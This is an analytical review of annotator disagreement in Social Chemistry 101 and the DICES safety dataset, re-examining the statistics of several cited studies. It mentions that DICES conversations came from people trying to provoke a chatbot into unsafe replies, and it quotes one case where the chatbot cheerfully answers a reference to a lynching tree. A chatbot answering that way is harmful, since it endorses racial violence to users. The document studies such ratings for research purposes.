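*Social Chemistry 101*, by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues, contains 292,000 general rules, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am," whereas each verdict in Scruples concerns one person's conduct in one story. Later studies of disagreement have mostly used one of its questions, which asked annotators to estimate how many other people would agree with a rule rather than to say whether they accepted it themselves. Unlike a split verdict on Reddit, a split among these annotators shows that they differ about what other people think, and they may still agree about the rule itself.

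### How crowd workers wrote and labeled the rules

In Social Chemistry 101, a rule of thumb joins a judgment ("it is rude") to an action (running a blender at 5am). Forbes and colleagues gathered about 100,000 short situations from four sources: the Reddit forum behind Scruples, a second Reddit forum where people post confessions, the advice column *Dear Abby*, and ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote rules of thumb for these situations.

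One situation could produce conflicting rules. For a narrator who asked her boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex, one rule was that it's okay to ask a partner to stop doing something you're uncomfortable with. Another was that it's not right to tell another person who to spend time with. Most people might accept both rules and still disagree about the narrator, because the rules don't settle which one matters more here. People can therefore largely agree on rules and still disagree a great deal about cases. However, Lee and Goldwasser found that most situations had only a few rules, usually all on one side, and they had to create opposing rules by replacing the judgment words with their opposites.

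Annotators also filled in a form about each rule. *Social Chemistry 101* gives the example "It's kind to sacrifice your well-being to take care of a sick person," written about someone who didn't want to be around a sick girlfriend. The annotator marked whether the rule was about morality, social norms or advice, or merely described how things are, and which moral foundations it involved. They then rated the action itself, from very bad to very good, and marked whether it was legal and how much cultural pressure there was for or against it. With 12 attributes for each rule, the dataset has more than 4.5 million labels and written descriptions.

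Almost none of Social Chemistry 101 can show disagreement between annotators. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that most of the rules have labels from only one annotator. The exceptions are 8,007 rules with five answers each and 400 rules with 50 answers each.

### Estimating other people's agreement

The question about agreement offers five answers: almost no one believes the rule (under 1 percent), people occasionally think this (5 to 25 percent), it is controversial (about 50 percent), it is a common belief (75 to 90 percent), or it is universally true. The slides for *Social Chemistry 101* define the last answer as over 99 percent, while Galarnyk and colleagues give it as over 90 percent. Under the 99 percent definition, an annotator who expects 95 percent of people to agree has no matching answer and must round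 up or down.

Social Chemistry 101 asks annotators how many people would agree with a rule, so it measures expected consensus rather than the annotator's own view. Someone who considers abortion always wrong and someone who considers it always acceptable can both answer that about half of people would agree with "It's okay to have abortion." *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) gives an example in which three of five annotators called this rule controversial, one called it a common belief, and one said that people occasionally think it.

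Expected consensus is also partly a factual matter. A survey could establish how many Americans accept the rule and which of the five annotators came closest. A perspectivist wants to preserve differences of moral viewpoint, but has less reason to preserve a wrong guess about a percentage. The guesses may still partly reflect people's own opinions because, as Galarnyk and colleagues note, people often overestimate how widely others share their views. Separating the opinion from the guess requires asking for both. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) records both whether people agree with statements such as "A ball is round" and whether they believe most others would.

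It also isn't clear which "people" the annotators had in mind. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) described the task to a language model in terms of the world population. The annotators all lived in the United States, and one who pictured their neighbors could reasonably answer differently from one who pictured the world.

### Common, universal and controversial rules

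Annotators usually chose "common belief." Lowmanstone and colleagues print 30 answers by one annotator, who chose it 23 times, "controversial" three times, and "occasionally" and "universally true" twice each. In their results for the 400 rules with 50 answers each, three versions of a system, each trained on different data, got exactly the same score (0.611) for predicting each rule's most common answer. The most likely explanation is that all three versions gave the same single answer for every rule, which would mean that answer was the most common one for roughly 73 percent of the rules.

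Lowmanstone and colleagues also give the full split for a few of the 400 rules.

| Rule | Almost no one | Occasionally | Controversial | Common | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shouldn't betray the trust of those they're close to | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| It's good to find proof of cheating you perceive to be happening | 0% | 0% | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| It's okay to enjoy powdered milk | 0% | 2% | 16% | 52% | 30% |
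| It's hurtful for a parent to enroll a child in classes without permission | 0% | 14% | 54% | 28% | 4% |
| It's expected that families will not get along well with their in-laws | 0% | 18% | 76% | 6% | 0% |

The first and last rules show why the usual measures of disagreement are misleading here. Every annotator expected a large majority to condemn betrayal, and they differed only over how large. Yet 44 percent of them did not choose the most common answer, compared with 24 percent for the rule about in-laws, where most annotators agreed that the public is divided. Both rules have an entropy of 0.99. By these measures, the rule about in-laws is no more contested than the one about betrayal, and the rule about powdered milk is more contested than either.

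The same thing happens among the rules with five answers. In a preview of 100 of them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, the annotators were unanimous on eight, including "It's good to budget your spending." Three have the highest possible disagreement score: that it's okay to say the n-word if it's in a textbook, that it's rude to bite your nails in public, and that you shouldn't believe in the "Elevator Game." The first is plausibly a moral controversy, but the third may just have puzzled people who had never heard of the game. "It is okay to have fun" has a higher disagreement score than "You shouldn't be best friends with an ex," probably because the annotators couldn't decide between "common" and "universal," not because more people object to fun. Much of the disagreement in this dataset is probably of that kind.

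### Who the annotators were

Wan and colleagues obtained the annotators' demographic records from Forbes. Of the annotators, 55 percent were women and 45 percent were men; 89 percent identified as white and 7 percent as Black. The largest age group was 30 to 39 (39 percent), followed by 21 to 29 (27 percent) and 40 to 49 (19 percent). About 44 percent had a bachelor's degree, and another 36 percent had an associate's degree or some college.

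Forbes and colleagues looked for correlations between annotators' traits and their labels, controlling for the rule or action and correcting for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, testing many combinations would produce some correlations by chance. For example, twelve attributes and nine traits make 108 tests, of which about five would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck.

Even with both precautions, a correlation of this kind could fail to detect a group-by-item interaction. Without annotator intercepts, the habits of a few prolific annotators could also look like those of a group.

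The measure of politics was especially weak because Forbes and colleagues inferred it from the voting record of the annotator's state. In a state that votes 55 to 45, this misclassifies 45 percent of voters. Suppose liberals and conservatives differ by 20 percentage points in how often they call some rule a common belief. Annotators from states that lean liberal by 55 to 45 would then differ by only 2 points from annotators in states that lean conservative by the same margin. A correlation close to zero would therefore be weak evidence that political views don't matter. A correlation that did appear might come from something else that varies by state, such as how rural the state is.

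Galarnyk and colleagues do not include religion among the traits they list for the annotators of the 400 rules. This is a serious gap because the dataset has rules about abortion, sex and marriage, on which religious annotators might differ from others.

### Predicting disagreement from text and demographics

Wan and colleagues asked whether a model could predict how much annotators would disagree about an item, and whether adding the annotators' demographics would improve the predictions. They trained the language model RoBERTa on the rules with five answers to predict the share of annotators who did not give the most common answer. One version received only the rule as input, a second also received the demographics of all five annotators, and a third received the rule and the demographics of just one. They did the same with the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media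 posts, each rated for offensiveness by three annotators.

| Input | Rules: F1 | Rules: squared error | Posts: F1 | Posts: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 52.3 | 0.056 | 66.0 | 0.086 |
| Text and the whole panel's demographics | 14.6–16.9 | 0.065–0.073 | 64.6–65.4 | 0.086–0.087 |
| Text and one annotator's demographics | 48.8–50.7 | 0.009 | 85.6 | 0.033 |

(The ranges cover two ways of wording the demographic information. Higher is better for F1, and lower is better for squared error.)

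Wan and colleagues conclude from the last row that demographic information helps, but it is strange that the improvement appears there. How far five people disagree depends on all five, so the whole panel's demographics should be more informative than one member's. Instead, the panel's demographics made the predictions worse for rules and left them about the same for posts.

The improvement more likely comes from duplication. To add one annotator's demographics at a time, Wan and colleagues made five copies of each rule, all with the same disagreement score. If some copies of a rule ended up in the training data and others in the test data, the system could have memorized the score. They acknowledge that this version amounts to oversampling, which the whole-panel version does not. Their further tests also suggest this explanation. When the system was given the rule and only one annotator's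 gender, the squared error was 0.008, as low as with all the demographic information together, even though one person's gender can't reveal how four other people voted. Training on five copies of each rule without demographics would have shown how much of the improvement came from the copying.

The poor results for whole panels aren't good evidence against demographic effects either. A system that learned to ignore useless information would have kept its F1 score of 52.3 on the rules, so the fall to about 15 suggests that training went badly. When Wan and colleagues replaced the share of dissenters with a yes-or-no label for whether anyone dissented, the system predicted "no" for every rule, with a squared error of 0.905. This implies that about 90 percent of the rules did have a dissenter, so always predicting "yes" would have been far more accurate. Nearly all the annotators were also white,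 so most panels had a similar racial makeup and the system could learn little about race.

Wan and colleagues then used simulated annotators to try to separate controversial texts from unrepresentative panels. They created 140 annotator profiles, one for each combination of four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges, and paired each profile with 600 texts from each dataset. They attributed the predicted disagreement to the text if it barely changed across profiles, and to the annotators if it changed a lot. The predicted disagreement barely changed for most rules.

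However, no new people judged the rules in this exercise. The predictions could have stayed the same because people of all kinds disagree about the same rules, or because the system had learned not to use demographic information. Many of the invented profiles also matched few or no real annotators. Wan and colleagues single out the rule that it's understandable to want to spend holidays with family. Its actual disagreement score was 0.5, but the prediction for the 140 profiles was 0.04. They take this as a sign that other annotators would have disagreed less, but an ordinary prediction error would look the same.

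### The 400 rules with 50 answers each

The 400 rules are much better suited to the question. They include 100 from each of the four sources. The 20,000 answers came from 100 annotators, so the average annotator judged 200 rules. If the assignment was random, any two annotators have about 100 rules in common. That is enough overlap to estimate each annotator's general tendency to expect agreement, even though the design is not fully crossed.

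Annotators can be compared by gender, education and parenthood. Galarnyk and colleagues count 56 women and 44 men, 62 people with a bachelor's degree and 38 without, and 36 parents and 64 people without children. The sample has too few non-white annotators for similar comparisons by race. Eighty-three annotators were white only, three were Hispanic, two were Black and two were Asian, with the rest in mixed categories. A typical rule has an answer from only one Black annotator, which is too few to show how Black people as a group judge the rule.

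Differences between groups on a single rule are uncertain, even for gender. An average panel has 28 women and 22 men. If half of each group in the wider population would call a rule a common belief, chance would still produce a gap of 28 percentage points or more about one time in 20. A researcher who searched the 400 rules for ones that divide men from women would therefore find about 20 gaps this large even if gender had no effect.

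Lowmanstone and colleagues tried to fill in the missing half of the table by predicting how each annotator would have answered the other rules. On average, the predictions reduced the variance in the answers. With the predictions added, the share of annotators who called the rule about in-laws controversial rose from 76 to 85 percent, and the share who gave the most common answer to the rule about proof of cheating rose from 64 to 78 percent. The completed table isn't usable as a crossed design, because an analysis of it would find less disagreement than the real annotators showed.

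They also trained a system with a separate output for each annotator and tested it on answers it hadn't seen. Its F1 score was about 0.61 on the rules with the least disagreement and 0.40 on those with the most. If the dissent on contested rules had come mainly from stable habits, such as always rounding up to "universal," a system that had learned each annotator's habits should have scored higher on them. This is weak evidence that much of the dissent is specific to the rule or is noise. A small system may miss habits that exist, and they didn't compare it with one given no information about the annotators.

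Galarnyk and colleagues designed their study to measure which demographic groups language models resemble. They asked 11 models from 2024 or earlier the same question about the 400 rules and compared each model's answers with the most common answer in each group. Nine models were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those aged 30 to 39. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, and three to those earning under $30,000. Six were closer to women and five to men.

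Galarnyk and colleagues never compare one human group with another, so their results don't establish that the young disagree with the old or the rich with the poor. A model may be closer to one group than another because the groups hold different views, or because the most common answer among a few people is an unreliable estimate. The $75,000 to $100,000 group had only 15 annotators, and about seven or eight of them answered each rule. The 11 models aren't independent tests, since a fluke in one group's answers affects all the comparisons. Using only the most common answer also hides how much group members disagree with each other.

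Galarnyk and colleagues report one figure for agreement among the humans, a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032, which is slightly less agreement than chance would produce. This figure can't have been calculated from all 50 individual answers to each rule. With 50 answers per rule, alpha can't fall below about −0.02, even if every rule receives the same mix of answers. The mix actually differs between rules, and the five in the table above alone give an alpha of about 0.23 when the answers are treated as unordered categories. Galarnyk and colleagues mention that their calculation can count a whole human group as one annotator, which may explain the discrepancy.

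A multilevel model of the 20,000 answers would address the question much more directly than either study does. It would include intercepts for rules and annotators, and a term for how each group's answers vary from rule to rule. The model could show whether men and women, or parents and people without children, expect different levels of agreement, and whether they differ only on certain rules. The results would still describe what 100 Americans thought other people believed.

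## DICES: the same 350 chatbot conversations rated by 104 people

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is a Google dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe. In its smaller part, DICES-350, every annotator rated every conversation. Scruples and Social Chemistry 101 lack this crossed design, so DICES-350 offers a much better chance of telling whether an unsafe rating reflects a strict annotator or a bad conversation. It also records each annotator's race, gender and age. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) deliberately describes differences between annotators as diversity rather than bias, but says that separating sincere beliefs from careless answers and badly designed questions needs more work.

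### Conversations and annotators

The 350 conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe answer. Each has at most five turns. About 22 percent of the 350 concern race, 14 percent politics and 10 percent gender. Aroyo and colleagues drew half from conversations earlier labeled "unsafe" and half from those labeled "safe," rather than sampling at random. Experts judged more than 40 percent of the 350 to be benign, mostly banter.

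Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit 120 annotators in the United States, ten for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They recruited 123 people and removed 19 for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. There were 57 women and 47 men. The age groups were less balanced than planned, with 49 people from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 from Generation X or older. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) used a similar recruitment plan for DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images.

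Annotator counts from before and after the filter show that it affected groups unequally, removing 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black annotators but none of the 22 Latine ones. Many of those removed were probably careless, but someone who sincerely considers all 350 conversations harmless gives the same answers as someone who clicks "safe" without reading. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that the checks also looked for people who disagreed with others unusually often. Like the vetting in Scruples, this makes the remaining annotators look more alike than the original recruits.

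In DICES-990, the larger part of the dataset, each annotator rated only some of the 990 conversations. There were 173 annotators, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, and Aroyo and colleagues removed 13 of them. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, which is still far more than the three to five that Aroyo and colleagues describe as usual.

### One "yes" among 16 questions

Annotators in DICES-350 answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, although *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that some judged the whole exchange. Eight questions were about harmful content, four were about unfair bias, and the rest were about misinformation, political affiliation, and policy violations such as promoting a brand. These answers determined the annotator's overall rating, which was "unsafe" if any answer was "yes," "unsure" if there was no "yes"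 but at least one "unsure," and "safe" if all 16 were "no." Just over 60 percent of the 36,400 overall ratings were "safe," 33 percent were "unsafe," and 6 percent were "unsure."

This rule can turn a small difference between annotators into a large one. Suppose one annotator answers "yes" at random to one question in 40, and another to one in 20. The first would rate 33 percent of conversations unsafe and the second 56 percent. The true effect is smaller, because real answers are not random and the same bad reply may draw a "yes" to several questions. The rule also hides some disagreement. If one annotator objects to a reply as biased and another as misinformation, DICES counts them as agreeing.

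Each conversation also has a gold label, which one expert from Google's trust and safety staff supplied and five others checked. The majority of the annotators disagreed with this label on 34 percent of conversations. On 30 percent, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe"; the reverse was true on only 4 percent. Annotator error could explain this only if the errors ran heavily toward "safe." A simpler explanation is that the experts applied a stricter standard, even though the rule of one "yes" already pushes the annotators toward "unsafe." The experts write the guidelines for safety ratings, so they may also have known rules that the annotators didn't. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares the same two sets of labels and traces the disagreements to the structure and content of the conversations and to the reasons people gave, so strictness is probably not the whole explanation.

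### Conversations and annotators differ by similar amounts

Homan and colleagues pooled both parts of DICES, a total of 1,340 conversations, 252 annotators and 101,286 ratings. They used Bayesian multilevel models with an intercept for each conversation and each annotator. Bayesian models combine the data with initial assumptions and give a range of plausible values for each quantity, called a credible interval.

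The simplest model has no demographic information. It assumes that every rating reflects an underlying score for how harmful the conversation seemed to the annotator:

> perceived harm = conversation's baseline + annotator's baseline + remainder

The annotator answers "unsafe" if the score is above an upper threshold, "safe" if it is below a lower threshold, and "unsure" if it is between the two. The thresholds are the same for everyone, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 1 by definition. Together, the two baselines account for 58.8 percent of the variance in perceived harm, which Homan and colleagues report as a conditional R² of 0.588. "Conditional" means that the figure counts the baselines as well as any other predictors.

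Dividing the 58.8 percent between conversations and annotators requires the spread of each set of baselines. The appendix gives standard deviations of 2.44 for conversations and 2.33 for annotators, but these can't be on the same scale as the remainder, since they would imply an R² above 0.9. They seem to be exponentiated, like the appendix's other estimates. One of its tables lists a correlation of 1.013, which is impossible unless it was exponentiated. Taking logarithms gives standard deviations of 0.89 for conversations and 0.85 for annotators, which imply an R² of 0.60, close to the reported value.

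On this reading, conversations account for about 32 percent of the variance, which reflects agreement about which conversations are worse. Annotators' strictness accounts for 28 percent, making it a large source of real disagreement, and the remainder is 40 percent. An average annotator would call a typical conversation unsafe about 17 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for an annotator one standard deviation stricter and 4 percent for one a standard deviation more lenient. Some of this difference may come from the rule that one "yes" makes a rating unsafe, and some people may be strict only because they read the questions more broadly.

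The remaining 40 percent contains group-by-item interactions, idiosyncratic disagreement and noise, which the model can't separate. Even the crossed part of DICES can't fully separate idiosyncratic disagreement from noise, because nobody rated the same conversation twice.

### Why neither R² is the demographic share

Homan and colleagues then added race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection to the model, and conditional R² rose from 0.588 to 0.604. This increase doesn't measure how much of the variance demographics explain, because the first model already gave each annotator a baseline. That baseline absorbs anything constant about the person, including any strictness shared with a group. Suppose all Black annotators had one level of strictness and all White annotators had another. Race would then explain every difference in strictness, but adding it to the model would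 barely change conditional R².

The two figures also seem to come from different sets of ratings. Forty-four annotators did not report their race, and a regression normally drops rows with missing values. Homan and colleagues don't say how they handled these annotators, but their measure of predictive fit suggests that the model with demographics used fewer ratings. The measure adds up a usually negative amount for each rating, so fewer ratings bring the total closer to zero. It was −56,412 for the model without demographics and −47,374 for the model with them. Demographics can't plausibly have improved the predictions that much when each annotator already had a baseline. If both models predicted about equally well per rating, the second used only about 85,000 of the 101,286 ratings.

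The missing ratings probably include many from annotators in India, who were supposed to make up half the annotators for each conversation in the second phase. In a later model, the estimate for South Asian annotators in that phase has a credible interval from about one twenty-seventh to 25 times the reference value, which is typical of such a model when it has almost no data.

The marginal R² counts the predictors but not the baselines. It was 0.281 in the model with demographics, but this isn't the demographic share either, because the predictors include the collection phase. Two largely different sets of annotators rated the 990 conversations in the first and second phases. The third phase, DICES-350, used new conversations, a higher proportion of which experts considered unsafe. Its annotators were also different, with none in India, and they answered 16 questions instead of 24. A difference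 between phases may therefore come from the conversations, the annotators or the questionnaire. Homan and colleagues also fitted models without the phase, on conversations that experts had rated for severity. These models have a marginal R² of about 0.27, but their predictors include the experts' severity rating, which is a property of the item.

Weighting each racial group's coefficient by its number of annotators gives a rough estimate that race alone accounts for about a quarter of the differences in strictness and a tenth of the total variance. Much of this comes from the South Asian annotators. DICES-350 had only 21 Asian annotators of any kind, so more than half of the 46 South Asian annotators must have come from the earlier phases. Many of them were probably in India, but the model has no term for country. Without this group, the same calculation gives about 13 percent of the differences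 in strictness and 5 percent of the total variance. Even these figures are probably too high, because chance makes estimated group differences larger than the real ones.

### Is there an effect of race alone?

Homan and colleagues conclude that safety ratings do not clearly vary by race alone, and that it matters mainly in combination with other traits, such as gender. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) seem to find otherwise. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, they report that Asian annotators gave "unsafe" ratings 39.1 percent of the time, compared with 28.7 percent for White annotators.

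Niu and colleagues use a many-facet Rasch model, a method from the scoring of exams. It describes how likely an examiner is to award one grade rather than the grade below:

> log-odds = examinee's performance − difficulty of the task − examiner's severity − difficulty of reaching that grade

All four quantities are on one scale, so an analyst can correct a candidate's grade for the examiner's severity. In DICES, the conversation corresponds to the candidate and the annotator to the examiner. The model resembles Homan and colleagues' simplest model, but it doesn't have to assume that severity follows a bell curve. Niu and colleagues also found that annotators differ in severity. However, the percentages for Asian and White annotators are simple averages, not adjusted for gender, age or education.

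Homan and colleagues base their conclusion on a model in which the effect of race can vary with gender, age, education and phase. In that model, the coefficient for a racial group compares only men of that group with White men in the first phase, holding education at college level and age at its average. The model without these interactions estimates the overall difference between each group and White annotators. Here are both sets of estimates, converted to the scale of perceived harm, with 95 percent credible intervals. Positive numbers mean that a group rated more strictly than White annotators.

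| Group | Overall difference | Difference among college-educated men in the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 1.12 (0.78 to 1.48) | 0.24 (−0.20 to 0.69) |
| Indigenous | 0.82 (0.21 to 1.44) | 0.16 (−0.74 to 1.09) |
| Latine | 0.25 (−0.12 to 0.62) | −0.22 (−0.79 to 0.36) |
| Black | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.53) | −0.19 (−0.77 to 0.39) |
| East Asian | −0.64 (−1.01 to −0.27) | −0.13 (−1.03 to 0.73) |

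In the model without interactions, South Asian and Indigenous annotators were clearly stricter than White annotators, and East Asian annotators were clearly more lenient. "No clear effect of race alone" applies only to the narrower comparison in the last column.

The two studies' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The interaction model implies a large difference on the conversations that make up DICES-350, where the estimated gap between South Asian and White men grows from 0.24 to 1.44. DICES-350 also groups South Asian and East Asian annotators together as "Asian", although their overall differences from White annotators are in opposite directions, so a single percentage for Asian annotators could describe neither group well.

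The raw gap of about 10 percentage points is suggestive, but it is weak evidence by itself. It rests on some 16,000 ratings, but these came from only about 20 to 30 people in each group. Homan and colleagues' estimates imply that individuals' rates of "unsafe" ratings vary with a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points. With groups this small, a 10-point gap would appear by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

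The gender results have a similar problem. Homan and colleagues report strong combined effects of race and gender, with South Asian women especially strict and East Asian women especially lenient. The difference between women and men was clearly lower for East Asian annotators than for White annotators (−0.77, with an interval from −1.46 to −0.08). It was 0.45 higher for South Asian annotators than for White annotators, but the interval includes zero (−0.14 to 1.04). South Asian women may well be strict mostly because South Asian annotators are strict in general.

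Younger annotators were stricter, although Homan and colleagues describe the effect of age inconsistently. In one place they write that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in a figure caption and the discussion they write that younger annotators were more likely to say "unsafe." The coefficients support the second version. The models code "unsafe" as the highest answer, and the coefficient for age is negative (−0.41 in the model without interactions). The coefficient for the experts' severity rating is positive, as expected if higher numbers mean "unsafe." The youngest and oldest groups differ by about 0.6 on the scale of perceived harm, which is less than one standard deviation of the annotators' baselines.

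### The lynching tree

In one of the 350 conversations, a person writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Of the 104 annotators, 61 rated this unsafe, 35 rated it safe and 8 were unsure. Homan and colleagues use this conversation as their introductory example because 70 percent of Black annotators rated it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White annotators. They suggest that generations of racial violence have made Black annotators more sensitive to a reference to lynching.

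The estimated overall difference between Black and White annotators is small and would produce a gap of only a few points. Nearly all of the 34-point gap is therefore specific to this conversation. This illustrates a group-by-item interaction, in which the gap between groups depends on the conversation being rated. The age difference here also runs against the general trend, with 67 percent of the oldest annotators rating the conversation unsafe, compared with 55 percent of Generation Z.

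This example is less strong as evidence. The percentages correspond to 16 of 23 Black annotators and 9 of 25 White annotators. If the two groups had the same view of this conversation, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in 50. With 350 conversations, several would show such a gap even if race had no effect on any of them. The content of this conversation does favor a real difference, because it makes one easy to predict. A stronger test would be to predict, before looking at the answers, which conversations Black and White annotators rate differently, and then check whether they do.

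A model could also measure how much such gaps vary across all 350 conversations by letting the effect of race differ for each conversation. Homan and colleagues describe a term that does this, but none of the models they report includes it. The share of DICES disagreement that comes from interactions like the one in the lynching tree example is therefore still unknown, although it could be estimated because every rater rated every conversation.

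Their models do include a coarser interaction, between race and the experts' rating of severity. Homan and colleagues noticed that racial groups differed more in the third phase, so they suspected that annotators of color react more strongly than White annotators to serious harm. The severity ratings clearly supported this only for Indigenous annotators, whose estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones. White annotators' chance rose by only 11 points, and the estimated effect of severity was almost exactly the same for Black annotators as for White annotators.

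Only ten annotators in the dataset identified as Indigenous, a category that combines American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and others. The multilevel model accounts for the small sample, but ten people are still not representative. Homan and colleagues also call it "striking" that Indigenous annotators with a high school education or less were more likely to say "unsafe." The credible interval for this effect includes zero, and the estimate is based on even fewer people.

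Differences between individuals seem to help predict ratings more than these interactions do. Among the conversations with severity ratings, letting the effects of gender, age, education and severity vary by race improved the score for predictive fit by 6 points. Letting sensitivity to severity vary by annotator, without any racial interactions, improved it by 39 points. Both gains are tiny for a dataset of this size, and Homan and colleagues don't report how uncertain they are. Still, they suggest that race does not capture all the differences in how people react to serious harm.

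### Agreement inside and outside a group

A group can have a viewpoint in common without being stricter or more lenient than others. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, look for this by comparing how much members of a group agree with one another and how much they agree with everyone else:

> group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

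Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement within the group, and a version of it that compares only people from different groups measures agreement with outsiders. Both correct for chance. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. A higher index means they agree more with each other, and a lower one means they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group combines people with different outlooks.

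Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether an index could be due to chance. They keep each annotator's answers but shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, so a Black woman's answers may now be labelled as a White man's. They recompute the index after each shuffle. If few of the shuffled groups give a value as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

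The test covered 20 groups in DICES-350: three defined by age, two by gender, five by race, and ten by race and gender together. No age group or gender passed, but these six groups did.

| Group | People | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| All Latine annotators | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
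| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The test as defined uses only shuffles on the same side as the observed value, so about one group in ten, or two of the 20, would pass a 5 percent threshold even if demographics had no effect. After Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected the index for multiple tests, only the group of nine White men still passed.

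A group can have an index above 1 because its members rate carefully, even if they have no distinct viewpoint. If two groups hold the same views but one often makes mistakes, the careful annotators will agree more with each other than with the careless ones, which gives them an index above 1. They will also agree with outsiders more than most people do. This fits the results for Latine annotators, Latine women and Black women, who all agreed with outsiders more than random groups did. The quality filter removed no Latine annotators, which is also consistent with careful work. A distinct viewpoint should raise agreement within the group and lower agreement with others. Among the groups with a high index, only White men show both, and the drop in their agreement with others was not statistically significant.

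White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe," and Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's cohesion to this strong preference. That can't be the main reason, because Krippendorff's alpha already corrects for a preference for one answer. White men must also have tended to rate the same conversations as unsafe.

Aroyo and colleagues report that White annotators agreed with one another significantly more than other racial groups did, as measured by entropy or by the share giving the most common answer. Neither measure corrects for chance agreement, and White annotators' answers match more often by chance because they said "safe" more often than most. Alpha does make this correction, and White annotators' alpha of 0.145 ties with that of Asian annotators as the lowest of the five racial groups. A claim that one group is more united than another may therefore depend entirely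 on whether the measure corrects for chance.

The low index for Asian women fits the models of Homan and colleagues, which estimate that South Asian women are strict and East Asian women lenient. Putting both in one group lowers the agreement within it. The lack of an age effect in GRASP is also compatible with the finding that younger people are stricter. The comparison with outsiders corrects for how often each group says "unsafe," so the index can easily miss a difference between groups that differ only in strictness.

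Agreement is low in every group. Even among Latine women, the most cohesive group, alpha is 0.238, and for random groups of annotators it is usually not far below 0.2. Knowing that two people belong to the same group therefore helps little in predicting whether they will agree on a conversation.

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Annotation alignment* by looking at individuals. They compared the ratings of each of 112 annotators with the average ratings across DICES-350 and found a median correlation of 0.51. An annotator's strictness has little effect on this figure, because a correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether one is higher. The figure is below 1 partly because annotators chose between "safe," "unsure" and "unsafe," and those three answers can't follow a finely graded average. But the correlations also varied widely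 among annotators of the same race and gender, so these traits leave much of the difference between individuals unexplained.

Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, to predict when one demographic group would find a conversation more unsafe than another group would, but it could not. The model may not have been capable enough, or there may have been little real difference between the groups to predict. With about 23 people in each of two groups, sampling error alone would often produce a gap of 15 percentage points on a single conversation, and only gaps of about 28 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

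## Misread instructions, unclear rules and unstable answers

In Homan and colleagues' analysis of DICES, differences in the conversations' baselines and the annotators' strictness left about 40 percent of the variance unexplained. Some of that remainder, and some of what looks like strictness, may come from annotators who misread the task, interpret an unclear rule in their own way, or would answer differently on another day. This disagreement doesn't reflect a hard moral question or a difference in values.

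*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a 2026 paper by Alex Oesterling and colleagues, divides the causes of disagreement about safety into operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. An operational failure is a mistake about the task, such as rating the wrong part of a conversation, and it calls for better training or quality control. Ambiguity means a rule's wording allows several readings, so someone should rewrite the rule. Pluralism means people hold different views of what is harmful, and the organizers have to decide how to accommodate them. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and pluralism overlap, for example in a policy that asks for answers encouraging freedom, equality and brotherhood. Making this policy more precise requires choosing whose idea of equality it will follow.

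### A rule set for each annotator

Asking annotators to explain their answers takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to infer each person's reasons from the labels alone. They call the result an annotator policy model.

The researchers first build a list of concepts that might matter for safety. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, goes through a set of texts and lists the relevant words and phrases. A program then removes near-duplicates and groups the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition." For DICES, the researchers also add concepts for what each side of the conversation does, such as "user: asks for advice" and "model: asks a follow-up question." A small language model then marks which concepts occur in each of the 350 conversations.

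An algorithm then looks for a short set of rules that reproduces one annotator's labels:

> unsafe if (concept A and concept B) or (concept C) or (concept D and concept E)

A conversation counts as unsafe if any rule applies, and as safe otherwise. Each additional rule or concept carries a penalty, which keeps the rule set readable. Rules can require that a concept be present but not that it be absent, which excludes absurd rules such as "unsafe if the text doesn't mention food."

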